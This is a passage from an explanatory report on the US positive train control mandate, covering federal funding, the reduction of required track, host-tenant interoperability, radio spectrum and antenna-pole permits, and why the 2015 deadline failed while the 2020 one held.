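| Loan | $967 million | New York's Metropolitan Transportation Authority | May 2015 |
| Grants for PTC | $197 million | 17 passenger railroads and state and local governments | May 2017 |
| Loans | $382 million | Boston's transit authority | December 2017 |

The grants came to about 7% of the $14 billion. More than half of the help was loans, which public railroads had to repay from fares and subsidies that were already too small. This may be why so much lending capacity went unused. In early 2018, one federal railroad loan program alone had about $31 billion available.

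At least two-thirds of the money arrived in May 2015 or later. The New York loan, for the Metro-North and Long Island railroads, came seven months before the original deadline, when the Long Island Rail Road already expected to finish in 2018. The Department of Transportation asked Congress in April 2014, and again in March 2015, for authority to give commuter railroads grants for PTC. Congress provided the money in a December 2015 law, and in May 2017 the department announced the recipients, 17 months after those railroads' original deadline. The Congressional Research Service reported a further $250 million in grants in 2018, which freight railroads could also receive.

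Earlier grants would probably have helped the railroads that were delaying orders for lack of money. Few commuter railroads expected to meet the deadline, and most of those had received public money, though with so few cases other differences could explain the result. Grants would have helped less where railroads were waiting for the shared freight system's back office server.

### How the required track shrank

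Railroads could also save money by equipping less track. The Act covered a freight line only if it carried cargo that is poisonous to inhale, so a company could remove a line from the mandate by moving its chlorine to another route.

FRA at first made this difficult. Its 2010 rule based the required network on traffic in 2008, before railroads had a reason to reroute any of it. A railroad could ask to drop a line that no longer carried passengers or toxic cargo, but the line had to pass two further tests. The Association of American Railroads sued over the tests in July 2010, and in March 2011 FRA settled by agreeing to propose removing them. FRA published the proposal that August, and its *Positive Train Control Systems (RRR)* (2012) removed the tests in May 2012. After that, the requirement depended on whether a line would carry passengers or toxic cargo at the end of 2015.

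According to the Congressional Research Service, a bill with the same aim would have removed about 10,000 of the 70,000 miles originally required. Trackside equipment cost about $50,000 a mile, so dropping those miles would have saved around $500 million, plus upkeep. Later counts of the required network range from 60,000 to 68,000 miles, probably in part because some count each track on a line separately. The final figure in 2020 was 57,536 route miles.

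FRA had already made smaller exceptions in 2010. Passenger railroads could leave PTC off up to about 1,900 miles, mainly where trains were few or slow. On freight lines with very little risk and no passenger trains, companies could skip the trackside work on about 300 miles and cut its cost by 80% on another 3,200, saving about $142 million in all. FRA also let small freight railroads run some trains without PTC on a larger company's equipped track, and gave others until the end of 2020 to equip their locomotives.

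The Act had covered the lines that lost the cargo mainly because of the danger of a toxic release, and rerouting removed that danger. But crews still worked on those lines, where freight trains could still collide, and track that dropped out of the mandate would have no PTC system to stop them.

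## Why was it hard to make different railroads' systems work together?

A railroad could have positive train control (PTC) running on all its own track and still be far from finished, because other companies' trains used that track too. Six railroads were in that position in March 2019, more than three years after the original deadline. Even after choosing compatible technology, railroads that shared track had to connect their computers, agree on who needed equipment, and then test each pairing separately.

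### One train crosses a boundary

A commuter train might leave its own railroad's track and continue onto a freight company's line, where the freight company is the host and the commuter railroad is the tenant. In this example, both use the shared freight system, the Interoperable Electronic Train Management System (I-ETMS).

Before a train leaves, its PTC system has to start exchanging information with every railroad whose track it will cross, as GAO explained in April 2020. The table lists the main items exchanged. It also draws on the Federal Railroad Administration's *Positive Train Control Interoperability and Networking Research* (2015), which maps the messages, and on a security study, Goel, Wijesekera and Bondi's *Identity Management for Interoperable PTC Systems in Bandwidth-Limited Environments* (2014).

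| What the locomotive needs | Where it comes from | When |
|---|---|---|
| Map of the host's track, signals and switches | Host's back office | Before the trip, with updates after any change |
| Train's identity and make-up, and a check on the crew | Railroad records, through the back office | At start-up |
| Movement authority and temporary speed limits | Host's dispatching system, through its back office | Before the boundary, then whenever they change |
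| State of signals and position of switches | Host's trackside radio units | On the approach to each one |
| Secret keys for checking the host's messages | Database on the locomotive | Before the boundary |

The timing matters because trains take a long time to brake. Suppose the host railroad has set a 30 mph limit that starts half a mile past the boundary, and the train needs a mile to slow to that speed. The locomotive's computer must have the limit at least half a mile before the boundary, while the train is still on its own railroad's track.

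The keys guard against false messages. Each message carries a code that the sender calculates from the message's contents and a secret key. The locomotive repeats the calculation and rejects the message if the codes differ. A locomotive without the next railroad's keys would have to reject all of that railroad's messages, even if it received them clearly.

Trackside units broadcast their status repeatedly, so a train can miss one message without harm. If one message in ten fails and the failures are independent, three in a row will fail about one time in a thousand. But failures tend to cluster, for example where a hill blocks the radio signal, so the risk would be higher.

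If PTC stops working during a trip, the train can usually continue at a lower speed. *PTC system use and failures*, in the online edition of federal regulations (eCFR), gives the limits in force in July 2026. On a line with ordinary block signals, the limit is 59 mph for passenger trains, 49 mph for most freight trains, and 40 mph for freight trains carrying cargo that is poisonous to inhale. Without block signals, the limits fall to 40 mph, or 30 mph with that cargo. The host must receive a report of the failure, and a train with faulty onboard equipment can go no farther than the next designated repair point. A tenant's train with a broken computer can therefore delay the host's trains behind it.

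### The three main systems

Most railroads under the mandate chose one of three systems, which GAO compared in July 2019. Making two railroads' systems work together is simplest when both use I-ETMS, one of the three.

| | I-ETMS | ACSES II | E-ATC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full name | Interoperable Electronic Train Management System | Advanced Civil Speed Enforcement System II | Enhanced Automatic Train Control |
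| How it finds the train | GPS | Transponders fixed to the track | Equipment in the track |
| Use of older equipment | New system, which enforces existing signals where there are any | Adds functions to existing train control | Adds functions to existing train control |
| Typical users | All Class I railroads and many of their tenants | Amtrak and commuter railroads in the Northeast | A few smaller railroads, such as TriMet in Oregon |

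A locomotive equipped only for GPS-based I-ETMS cannot use ACSES transponders. Where passenger trains with ACSES share track with freight trains that use I-ETMS, the railroads must install both systems either on the locomotives or along the track. The freight railroads planned to install both along the track between Boston and Washington.

Amtrak itself needed three systems. According to the Amtrak Office of Inspector General's *Safety and Security* (2020), Amtrak used ACSES in the Northeast, I-ETMS on most of the rest of its network, and, in Michigan, a system that relies on trackside servers. The Michigan system and ACSES both dated from 2000. The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) had helped pay for both because it wanted to explore different technologies, one for high-speed trains and one for slower ones.

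Railroads that chose the same system could also end up with versions that did not match. FRA officials told GAO that ACSES had no common set of specifications. Several suppliers wrote its software, and each railroad adapted it to the equipment it already had. Even railroads with the same supplier might run different versions. In June 2019, about 20 boundaries in the Northeast still needed work before trains could cross them without interrupting PTC. One remedy was for a railroad to install its own transponders and trackside units past the boundary so that the two systems overlapped.

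### How standard-setting moved to the railroads

Federal Railroad Administration (2022) guidance applies the duty to make systems work together to both hosts and tenants. That duty does not specify the format for sending a speed limit by radio, or how one railroad's computer should request another's track map. Without a common standard, each pair of railroads would have had to create its own.

The four largest freight railroads took on that job for I-ETMS. Before the mandate, several companies had not worried about whether their separate systems would work together, according to the Congressional Research Service. Union Pacific, CSX and Norfolk Southern got FRA's approval for the I-ETMS design in August 2011, almost three years after the Act. BNSF planned to convert its earlier system once the new software was available.

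The freight railroads' association told GAO that the industry had finished 27 of its 34 interoperability standards by September 2015, less than four months before the deadline. The count does not show how important the remaining seven were, but a supplier cannot finish software for an interface that its customers are still defining. Nineteen of the 29 railroads GAO interviewed said that ensuring interoperability was or might become an obstacle.

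Leaving this work to the railroads made sense because they knew their own dispatching systems and FRA did not have a finished design to impose. But in practice, mainly the largest track owners could choose a technology. Most commuter and small freight railroads ran on track owned by a large freight company or Amtrak, so they largely had to adopt the system the owner had developed.

### Why hosts and tenants had to wait for each other

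A tenant cannot run its trains with PTC until the host has equipped the track, and the host cannot finish until its tenants have equipped their locomotives and shown that the equipment works on its line. One host told GAO in 2015 that its track would be ready by the deadline but that several tenants were further behind. It would have to find a safe way to let their unequipped trains use the line.

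FRA's approach to penalties added to the difficulty, because a host that equipped its track early could be held responsible for other companies' delays. Officials said they might not penalize a tenant whose host had not equipped its track, but a host might face penalties if it let tenants without an exemption run unequipped trains on track that had PTC.

The host first had to work out which tenants needed PTC. One Class I railroad had 260 tenants to assess. By May 2015, seven months before the deadline, it had identified four that would need to install the equipment and was still assessing the others. For each tenant, it had to consider the legal exemptions, the track the tenant used and whether operating restrictions could replace PTC. Some hosts required the equipment even where the law did not, because an unequipped train would have to run slowly and hold up other traffic.

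Small railroads needed to know whether and when to equip for PTC before they could plan, but three small freight railroads and one commuter railroad told GAO that their Class I hosts had given them little guidance. By contrast, three small freight railroads and three commuter railroads said their hosts were keeping in touch. The contractor for FRA's networking study, which ended in September 2014, found that many small freight railroads had not yet met their Class I hosts to discuss PTC.

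FRA officials told GAO that the agency would not get involved, because this was a commercial arrangement between two private entities. That explanation was reasonable for disputes over who should pay. It was less convincing when a tenant could not find out whether it needed the equipment, because the delay affected whether both companies could comply with a federal safety law. Many commuter railroads were also public bodies, not private entities. FRA later became more involved, and in summer 2019 it began meeting with 72 small freight tenants to review their plans.

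By then some host railroads were setting earlier deadlines than the government. Certain small railroads that ran no more than four unequipped trains a day on PTC lines could legally have waited until the end of 2023, but their hosts required them to be ready by the end of 2020.

### From an agreement to live trains

A host and tenant began by agreeing on the work, equipping the tenant's locomotives and scheduling tests. They also had to link their back office servers, a step railroads call federation, so the servers could exchange track data and speed limits. They then repeated the laboratory tests, field tests and operation with live trains that each had gone through with its own system.

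Railroads using I-ETMS had to link their back offices before laboratory or field testing, because the locomotive depends on the data those offices exchange. But railroads using ACSES could link theirs later, because transponders on the track supply some of the information.

Some small railroads had expected to use their host's back office, then learned they might need their own, which could be expensive and require staff they did not have. In the study for FRA, the contractor tested a shared network as an alternative and used it to start up a real onboard computer in a laboratory with simulated railroads. The small railroads were interested, but the study did not settle how they would pay for the service.

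Nobody could tell GAO how long a typical pairing of host and tenant took. An FRA specialist said that one railroad might complete its field tests in four days, while another needed weeks because its track was available only at certain times. Class I hosts averaged about 18 tenants, compared with about three for commuter hosts, so they had to set priorities. One Class I host started with commuter railroads to protect passengers, then turned to other Class I railroads because it shared so many miles of track with them, and left the smallest freight railroads until last.

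Chicago was especially difficult. It handles a quarter of the country's freight rail traffic, and nearly 500 freight trains and more than 700 passenger trains pass through each day. One commuter line there alternated between its own track and the tracks of four other railroads, so all five had to coordinate their work before PTC could cover the whole route.

Chicago's railroads also depended on a fix for the locomotives' onboard I-ETMS computers, which did not have enough memory to hold track data from several large railroads. This had prevented the biggest companies from using PTC on each other's lines. The supplier delivered a partial solution in March 2019, seven months late, and the four largest freight railroads could then begin to work together. A company testing trains only on its own track might never have run out of memory, which helps explain why such a basic fault was still causing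 delay more than ten years after the Act.

### How the last pairs finished

In March 2019, 38 (17%) of the 227 host and tenant pairs that needed interoperability had achieved it. That figure understates the progress, because FRA counted a pair only when the tenant was using PTC on all of the host's track. Another 89 pairs were testing, 82 were installing equipment, and 18 had not started.

The table shows how the share rose. The first two figures come from GAO and the others from FRA, including a quarterly update (Federal Railroad Administration, 2020). The June figure is calculated from the increase FRA reported over the following three months.

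| Date | Pairs complete |
|---|---|
| 31 March 2019 | 17% |
| 31 December 2019 | 38% |
| 30 June 2020 | About 65% |
| 30 September 2020 | 84% |
| 29 December 2020 | All, according to the railroads |

More than 60% of host-tenant pairs finished in the last year. At the start of that year, small freight hosts had completed none of their 25 pairs, while Class I hosts had completed half of their 119. The total number of pairs changed slightly, partly because some tenants received exemptions.

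Progress sped up partly because a later software update removed the memory limit for I-ETMS users generally, solving the problem once for many railroads. Experience also helped. One railroad told GAO that some tests that had taken two days now took one. The COVID-19 pandemic made it harder for suppliers to travel, but it also reduced traffic, and some railroads used the free track and staff for testing.

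Other pairs of railroads met the deadline with temporary arrangements. The software for moving trains smoothly across certain boundaries was not going to be ready in 2020, so FRA accepted manual procedures that gave the same protection. The railroads could then count as finished while their suppliers kept working on the software into 2021 or later.

New Jersey Transit and Amtrak were among the last to make their systems work together. A month before the deadline, New Jersey Transit's trains could not yet operate fully with PTC on Amtrak's track. On 17 November the two railroads had sent FRA a plan that included temporary speed limits on both sides of their boundary, so that trains would receive the necessary data before crossing. The Amtrak Office of Inspector General reported that Amtrak was prepared to keep New Jersey Transit off its track if FRA rejected the plan. On 29 December FRA announced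 that railroads had reported interoperability between every host and tenant that needed it. PTC was protecting the trains by then, but crossing some boundaries between railroads was still slower or took more work than the railroads intended.

### Would a single national design have been faster?

Congress or FRA could have chosen one design for every railroad. Railroads would then not have had to install two systems on the same line, and small companies would have known earlier what to buy. A single design would also have made it easier to start a new train service across two networks. The Congressional Research Service warned in 2018 that different PTC systems could make such a service too expensive.

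An FRA-funded experiment suggests that a common design was technically possible. *Interoperable Communications-Based Signaling Project* (Petit, 2009) describes a laboratory test in which four competing suppliers adapted their existing equipment to published industry standards. The test simulated four connected stretches of railroad, one for each supplier. All four suppliers' trackside equipment worked together, and onboard equipment from two of them could control trains across the whole route. A train could get signal and switch information for the next stretch before entering it.

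The test used prototypes and a simulated radio network. It also left out the component that converts temporary speed limits, which are among the most important data a train needs at a boundary, into a form the system can use. Petit called the project part of a pathway toward full train control. A government that adopted this design in 2009 would still have needed years to develop it.

The freight railroads' experience also suggests that a common design would have saved less time than it might seem. They chose one system, but their locomotives still ran short of memory, their back offices needed linking, and each pair of railroads had to find time on busy track. European countries have struggled for decades to make train control work across borders, though GAO cautioned that their main project had different goals and is hard to compare with PTC.

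Requiring a single design could have delayed some railroads. If the government had required the shared freight system, the few railroads that had avoided it would also have had to wait for its back office server, which was late.

Dependence on one supplier is another risk, even without a national design. Goel and colleagues obtained several sets of PTC radios to test their security, but the supplier, Meteorcomm, refused to provide the software needed to run them. The company said its radios had no known vulnerabilities and offered to test the researchers' code itself. The researchers instead built their own version of the trackside messaging system and used it to demonstrate weaknesses in the published protocol. Such a refusal would be more serious if a rule required every railroad to buy one company's product, because no railroad could switch to a competitor.

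Large railroads could also use a shared system to keep out rivals, for instance by upgrading it and forcing tenant railroads to spend more. The Congressional Research Service called these concerns hypothetical in 2018 and knew of no complaints to regulators.

Common rules for how equipment communicates would have carried less risk than a single compulsory product. Suppliers could have competed to build the equipment, as they did in the 2009 test, and railroads could have kept systems that already worked if they added the common interface. FRA could have set deadlines for finishing those rules and for each host to tell its tenants whether they needed PTC. Pairs of railroads would still have had to test together, but small tenants could have started planning sooner. To do this well, the agency would have needed more staff than the ten PTC specialists and one supervisor it had in 2013.

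## How did radio spectrum and antenna permits hold up the work?

Positive train control (PTC) depends on radio, but the 2008 Act gave railroads neither frequencies nor money to buy them. The largest freight companies had bought nationwide frequencies just before the law passed, while some commuter railroads were still short of them after the 2015 deadline. The freight companies' main problem was antennas. In 2013 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) asked them to stop putting up trackside antenna poles because they had skipped a required review, and they lost about a year of installation. Neither the frequency shortage nor the halt in installation explains most of the five-year delay.

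### Why trains needed their own channels

All the trains and trackside units in an area have to exchange PTC messages by radio. If two radios transmit on one frequency at once, a receiver within range of both may get neither message. Railroads avoid this by giving radios different frequencies or time slots, so the number of channels limits how many trains and trackside units can work in one area. Chicago, where 11 railroads planned to share the same block of frequencies, needs many more channels than a remote single-track line.

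The freight railroads chose the band from 220 to 222 megahertz (MHz). The FCC's *PTC-220, LLC, Request for Waiver to Facilitate Deployment of Positive Train Control* (2015) explains that they did so because signals in this band travel much like those at 160 MHz, which railroads already used along nearly all their track. They could therefore put PTC transmitters on many of the several thousand towers they already had. But the whole band would hold only 80 PTC channels, each 25 kilohertz wide, and electric utilities and other companies held licenses for part of it.

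The upper half of the band was also hard to use. The FCC had set it aside for mobile radios and the lower half for fixed base stations. In 2009 it let the railroads use both halves for both purposes, but it still limited base stations in the upper half to 50 watts and to antennas 7 meters above average terrain. In the lower half, the limits were 500 watts and 150 meters. Over flat ground, the radio horizon of an antenna *h* meters high is about 4.1√*h* kilometers away, or 11 kilometers for a 7-meter antenna and 50 for a 150-meter one. The higher antenna could therefore cover up to 21 times the area.

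In February 2013 the railroads asked the FCC to lift these limits. Their studies showed that in major urban areas they would need every channel they had, with the upper half at full power. They could not finish radio plans for Chicago, New York, Los Angeles and other large markets without the change. The FCC agreed in March 2015, two years after the request and nine months before the deadline. Some of that time went into negotiations with a rural telecommunications cooperative and an electric utility, which feared interference and dropped their objections in October 2014.

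### Buying frequencies from other companies

Congress neither reserved frequencies for PTC nor ordered the FCC to do so, FCC official Charles Mathias told a House subcommittee in *Statement of Charles Mathias* (2015). He said that taking frequencies back from companies that already held licenses would have been slow and might have led to lawsuits, so the FCC encouraged railroads to buy or lease frequencies from those companies.

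This suited the freight railroads, which had bought nationwide licenses in the 220 MHz band a few months before the Act. The seven Class I companies held the licenses through a joint venture, PTC 220 LLC, which could also lease frequencies to other railroads. Their choice led Amtrak and the commuter railroads to the same part of the spectrum, where the smaller railroads had to lease from the joint venture or find another seller.

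An Amtrak executive told senators in June 2015 that the FCC had not accepted Amtrak's requests for frequencies from the agency's own inventory, according to Next TV's *FCC*. The American Public Transportation Association, which represents commuter railroads, also asked the FCC for free spectrum on public safety grounds. The FCC refused, the association said in a statement printed in METRO Magazine's *FRA report finds most railroads will miss PTC deadline* (2015).

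The FCC acted quickly once a railroad had found a willing seller. It approved Amtrak's spectrum purchase for the line between Boston and New Haven overnight, and its purchase for the line between New York and Washington in two days. Railroads had more trouble reaching agreements with license holders. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Status of Positive Train Control Implementation* (2015) explains that some license holders were using their frequencies and would not sell, while others wanted terms that railroads considered unfair. In another case, a court had to decide who owned the license before anyone could sell it.

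Metrolink, the Los Angeles commuter railroad, faced a different obstacle. It wanted to buy a spectrum license from a company while the FCC was holding a formal hearing on whether that company was fit to hold licenses. In September 2014, the FCC agreed to separate Metrolink's purchase from the case (FCC, 2014). Metrolink still had frequencies to use during the dispute because it had been able to lease some from PTC 220 LLC.

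In an April 2015 survey by the public transportation association, which GAO later cited, more than 54% of commuter railroads said they lacked the spectrum they needed. The survey's percentages are consistent with 13 of 24 railroads. Eleven of the 13 had acquired no spectrum. One of the 13 was using a system that needed none, so only half of the 24 lacked spectrum they needed.

Spectrum was not yet delaying some of these railroads. One was waiting for FRA to approve its system before looking for frequencies, and several were negotiating leases. Only two of the 13 commuter railroads that GAO interviewed that year said spectrum was still a challenge. But one railroad in the survey had been working with its neighbors for several years and did not know whether there was "a reasonable path forward."

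A few railroads still lacked the spectrum they needed after the deadline passed. The FCC's *Proposed Order of Modification* (2016) shows that New Jersey Transit and Philadelphia's SEPTA had to run PTC in eight counties outside the area that a key license covered. The FCC changed the license to help them in March 2017. By then, Congress had made acquiring spectrum a condition for getting extra time.

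### Interference between Boston and New Haven

In the Northeast, Amtrak and the freight railroads were installing different PTC systems whose radios used the same part of the spectrum. The railroads had repeatedly assured the FCC that the systems would not interfere with each other. On 29 May 2015, seven months before the deadline, they told FCC staff that the radios would disrupt each other between Boston and New Haven if they used the same block of frequencies. Either system could lose messages or stop working.

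Engineers call one form of this problem desensitization. A strong transmitter close to a receiver, on a nearby frequency, overloads the receiver and keeps it from picking up a weaker signal from farther away. In open space, signal power falls with the square of distance, so a signal from 50 feet away arrives 10,000 times as strong as one sent with equal power from 5,000 feet away. Railroads could fit filters, use directional antennas or move the two systems' frequencies farther apart, but the last option required spectrum, which was scarce in the Northeast.

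Amtrak told GAO that the interference should not stop it from finishing by the end of 2015. But the two groups reported the conflict to FCC only after Amtrak had chosen its equipment and bought its frequencies. That timing shows a weakness in leaving each group of railroads to design its own radios.

### Ten thousand poles

The freight railroads also needed poles for their trackside antennas. The FCC's *Comment Sought on Scoping Document for Development of a Proposed Program Comment* (2013) describes poles 25 to 65 feet tall, one to two miles apart, in holes usually 5 to 10 feet deep. Nearly all would stand in the stone roadbed beside the track, where railroad construction had already disturbed the ground, though some holes would go deeper than the earlier digging.

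Because the antennas use licensed frequencies, federal law requires the FCC to consider how the poles affect the environment and historic places. Native American tribes have a right to take part in this review. The Federalist Society's *Modernizing the Tribal Consultation Process for Wireless Infrastructure Siting* explains that this right extends beyond tribal land, because a site elsewhere may lie in a tribe's ancestral homeland. The FCC's procedures for wireless structures dated from 2001 and 2005.

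In 2013 the FCC learned that the freight railroads had put up about 10,000 poles without this review, and that May it asked them to stop building. The FCC had understood that most antennas would go on existing structures, but the railroads now planned more than 20,000 additional poles. The FCC and its partners normally completed 10,000 to 12,000 reviews a year for the whole wireless industry, so the railroads' poles would roughly double their work for two years.

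The railroads began filing through the FCC's usual system, but the agency soon asked them to stop while it designed a special procedure. That autumn, the FCC arranged meetings with tribes in Tulsa and Rapid City. Tribes in some of the most important areas resisted discussing future poles until the FCC and the railroads had dealt with the ones already standing. ICT, a Native American news outlet, reported that tribal preservation officers wondered whether the railroads' new interest in consulting them was "simply window dressing."

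In January 2014 the FCC let the railroads file for a limited set of locations and proposed a faster review for the rest. The next month Edward Hamberger, head of the freight railroads' association, criticized the plan (*Testimony of Edward R. Hamberger*, 2014). He said that a tribe could still demand field work and detailed studies even if it could not name a site that the poles might harm, and that the FCC had set itself no firm deadline for settling disputes.

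The Advisory Council on Historic Preservation, the federal agency that oversees historic reviews, approved a streamlined procedure on 16 May 2014. It covered poles up to 75 feet tall on existing railroad land, but applied on tribal land only with the tribe's consent (Steinberg 2014, *Implementing the Positive Train Control Program Comment*). Most poles became exempt from historic review after basic checks, and other federal agencies no longer had to review the same poles separately.

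The FCC settled the dispute over the existing poles at the same time. Its agreements with the seven Class I railroads, dated 19 May (Kaplan Kirsch, *Rail Law Alert No. 15*, 2014), let them start using nearly 11,000 poles built before the end of May 2013. In return, the railroads created a $10 million fund for tribal and state preservation projects, or about $900 a pole. In May 2026, the ACHP extended the streamlined procedure for another ten years (ACHP 2026).

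### Who was at fault?

Hamberger said the industry had worked with the FCC for years on spectrum and was "surprised to learn just last year" that the poles needed review. He pointed out that other structures on railroad land did not go through this review. Yet he also told Congress that reviews of the railroads' other antenna structures usually took three to five months per location. His members therefore knew that the FCC reviewed antenna structures, and should at least have asked about the new poles before building 10,000 of them.

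The government agencies failed to coordinate. Railroads filed their PTC implementation plans with FRA in 2010, but in 2013 FCC still expected most antennas to go on existing structures. FRA officials told GAO that they had not anticipated the problem either. A 2013 news article reposted by BLET, the locomotive engineers' union, reported that the people who wrote the law had apparently missed it too.

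The railroads were responsible for the unreviewed poles, but they would have faced a delay even if they had followed the rules from the start. The 11,000 existing poles and the 22,000 that Hamberger said were still to come were about as many as FCC normally reviews in three years. The railroads needed a special procedure either way, and the agencies took about a year to produce one after FCC recognized the problem. If FRA and FCC had compared plans in 2010, they could probably have had the procedure ready by 2011, before most of the poles went up.

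### How much of the delay did this cause?

Railroads told GAO that they had lost at least a year on the poles, which fits the time from the halt in May 2013 to the settlement in May 2014. Hamberger testified that the construction moratorium lasted eight months. His figure is probably shorter because FCC began accepting some applications in January 2014.

A lost year of pole building delayed the whole project by a year only if everything else was waiting for the poles. The freight railroads' association had forecast that 40% of the network would have PTC by the end of 2015. In April 2014 it cut that forecast to 20% and blamed the FCC. The cut amounted to about 12,000 miles of a network of about 60,000. But even the earlier forecast left 60% of the network unfinished at the deadline. In its statement, reposted by SMART Union, the association also mentioned late back office software and the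 difficulty of mapping the track.

The halt may also have slowed testing, since the railroads could not use the poles they had already built until the settlement. But the freight railroads' back office server was still in final testing 16 months later, so with more poles the railroads could have tested more of the radio network, but not the finished system.

The railroads were also slow to use the new procedure. By June 2015 they had submitted roughly 8,500 poles, which FCC could have accepted in about three months at its limit of 1,400 every two weeks. Mathias said the railroads had used only 21% of the system's capacity. That figure slightly understates their progress, because FCC had room for nearly 40,000 poles, far more than the railroads needed. They had submitted more than a third of the poles that required review. In GAO's interviews, one Class I railroad expected to finish submitting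 its locations in 2015 and another in 2017.

By 2015, eight of the 29 railroads that GAO interviewed still named antenna pole approval as a challenge, including three of the four largest freight companies. Seven named spectrum, and far more named component development and testing. Getting spectrum could delay a commuter railroad by more than a year, but many commuter railroads were also waiting for a host railroad to equip its track.

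The largest freight companies all faced the same year-long halt in pole installation, yet CSX and Norfolk Southern expected to finish three years after BNSF. The halt might have delayed each company by up to a year, but it does little to explain the three-year gap.

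## Why did the 2015 deadline fail and the 2020 deadline hold?

The 2015 deadline failed because almost every railroad was going to miss it, and Congress would not risk shutting down the rail network to enforce it. The 2020 deadline held mainly because railroads had enough time to finish. Fines had little effect on either deadline, but the 2015 extension law probably helped railroads meet the second one, since it offered the last two years only to those that had installed all their equipment by the end of 2018.

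### How little FRA knew before 2015

The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) had to approve each railroad's implementation plan, which listed the lines to equip with positive train control (PTC) and when. The railroads filed these plans in 2010, and FRA approved them the same year. FRA could not accept a completion date after 2015, so a railroad that fell behind could not lawfully file a schedule showing when it actually expected to finish.

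In October 2012 railroads asked whether FRA could approve a plan with a completion date after the deadline. FRA replied that it could do so only on condition that Congress changed the law, and it encouraged the largest freight companies to send realistic dates anyway. Nearly three years later, FRA officials told GAO that no railroad had updated its plan to show a later date. But one commuter railroad said it had filed such a plan, which was in a "suspended state" because FRA could not approve it.

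Railroads also had to report their progress every year, including anything that was holding them up. GAO reviewed several of the 2014 reports and found that one railroad had described its difficulties, including a lack of money, while three others had not. FRA officials admitted that they could not track individual railroads' progress from the reports. The freight and commuter associations published their own updates, but these mostly gave industry-wide totals and included little about the small freight railroads. When Congress asked in 2015 for details on each railroad, FRA did not have them ready, so its own progress report came out late.

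FRA set up a seven-person task force that May to collect better data. Responses to its first survey were due on 15 September, three and a half months before the deadline. That month, GAO was still recommending that FRA develop an enforcement strategy.

In 2012 FRA had only ten PTC specialists and a supervisor to oversee 37 railroads and more than 60,000 miles of track. GAO reported in 2013 that the agency could not station an inspector at each railroad, so the railroads submitted their own test results and FRA staff audited a selection. The same small staff had to review every final safety plan, some of which later reached 5,000 pages.

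Understaffing at FRA did not cause the railroads to miss the 2015 deadline, because only two final plans had arrived by late July of that year. FRA and the railroads had feared that the plans would all arrive at once and overwhelm the staff, and understaffing would have become a serious problem if more railroads had been ready. Reviews did later prove slow. By February 2019, when FRA had 32 people on this work, including contractors, a review had taken 331 days on average, compared with the 180 days in FRA's own rules.

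### Three years of warnings

FRA told Congress in August 2012 that railroads were unlikely to finish on time. It asked for authority to set later dates for individual railroads, rather than for the whole industry, based on how hard each had tried and what it was doing to reduce risk in the meantime. It also asked for authority to let railroads use PTC on some lines before full certification, and to approve other safety technology in place of PTC, mainly for commuter and small freight railroads. GAO advised Congress in August 2013 to consider granting all three requests.

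Congress had already considered extending the deadline in 2012. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Senate passed a transportation bill that would have allowed extensions of one year at a time, up to the end of 2018, for railroads that had made a good-faith effort. A House committee approved a looser bill that would have moved the deadline to 2020 for all railroads and let them use other ways of reducing the risk of a toxic release on lines without passenger trains. The final transportation law that July left out PTC.

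In June 2013 the freight and commuter railroad associations supported FRA's request for flexibility to decide case by case, but they also asked for a simpler, general extension to 2018. One freight company told GAO that giving extra time only to late railroads would unfairly penalize those that finished on time. Critics at a Senate hearing that month said that case-by-case decisions would take too much staff time. The Department of Transportation repeated the request for case-by-case powers in 2014 and again in March 2015.

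The Senate's 2012 approach would probably have worked better than waiting. Railroads could have filed honest schedules three years earlier, and FRA could have held them to those schedules.

### Why fines were a weak threat

FRA could fine a railroad that missed the deadline, but the size of the fine depended almost entirely on how FRA chose to count violations. Reyes, FRA's chief counsel, gave the figures that applied in early 2018. FRA's guideline was $16,000 for each stretch of track where a railroad had not finished implementing train control. The law allowed anything from $853 to $27,904 for an ordinary violation, and FRA could impose the fine once, monthly, or daily.

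The table shows what that meant for a railroad with 100 unfinished segments.

| How FRA counts | Amount per segment | Total for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Once, at the legal minimum | $853 | $85,300 |
| Once, at the guideline | $16,000 | $1.6 million |
| Daily, at the guideline | $16,000 | $584 million |
| Daily, at the ordinary maximum | $27,904 | $1.02 billion |

At a 7% discount rate, a railroad that put off a $1 billion purchase for a year would save about $65 million. A single round of guideline fines would cancel about nine days of that saving. Daily fines at the maximum would cancel the whole year's saving in 24 days.

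FRA had the power to make delay very expensive, but it had no believable plan to fine nearly every railroad at once. Lowy (2015), in *Freight railroads demand Congress give them more time to improve safety*, reported that Sarah Feinberg, the agency's acting head, said it would enforce the law and might impose fines. In June 2015 Feinberg testified that fines could begin on 1 January 2016, and gave the example of $25,000 for willfully failing to finish a segment. But many of the late railroads were public bodies, and heavy daily fines would have taken money from the same budgets that paid for PTC. FRA had also never fined anyone over the mandate. It issued its first violation notices in 2017, almost nine years after the law passed.

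### The threat to stop the trains

Railroads worried more about lawsuits. If a train without PTC had crashed in January 2016, the victims' lawyers could have argued that the company knew it was breaking federal law by running the train. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Railroads, Shippers, Labor, and Retailers Agree that the Positive Train Control Deadline* (2015), a page arguing for an extension, listed insurance and legal claims among the railroads' reasons for considering a shutdown. It also mentioned laws that protect rail workers from having to knowingly break safety rules.

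On 13 July 2015, the Surface Transportation Board, which regulates the business side of railroads, wrote to the industry about the busy autumn season. BNSF replied that summer that passenger and freight trains might both stop running on its PTC lines after the deadline. CSX thought it "premature" to say what it would do.

Senator John Thune of South Dakota, who chaired the Commerce Committee, then asked the board and the railroads what would happen without an extension, and the committee published their answers. Thune told Reuters that this was "sort of the seminal moment" (Carrier Management, 2015). According to the same article, antitrust concerns had until then kept the railroads from planning a joint campaign.

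The board's answer mattered because freight railroads have a legal duty to carry goods, including toxic chemicals, for any customer who makes a reasonable request. The letter is more cautious than Reuters suggested when it described it as a favorable interpretation of the law for the railroads. The board's chairman, Daniel Elliott, wrote that the duty "is not absolute" and that railroads could lawfully suspend service for reasons such as safety (Surface Transportation Board, 2015). But he also wrote that a shutdown caused by a railroad's own failure to comply with the 2008 Act would be new to the board, and he declined to predict how it would rule.

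Within a week, the large freight railroads were sending Thune detailed warnings. According to Progressive Railroading, Union Pacific planned to announce before Thanksgiving that it would stop accepting cargo that is poisonous to inhale, which made up 27,000 carloads a year. It also planned to end commuter trains on its lines by midnight on 31 December. Those were the two kinds of traffic that brought a line under the mandate, so a railroad that stopped carrying both could argue that the law no longer required PTC on its track.

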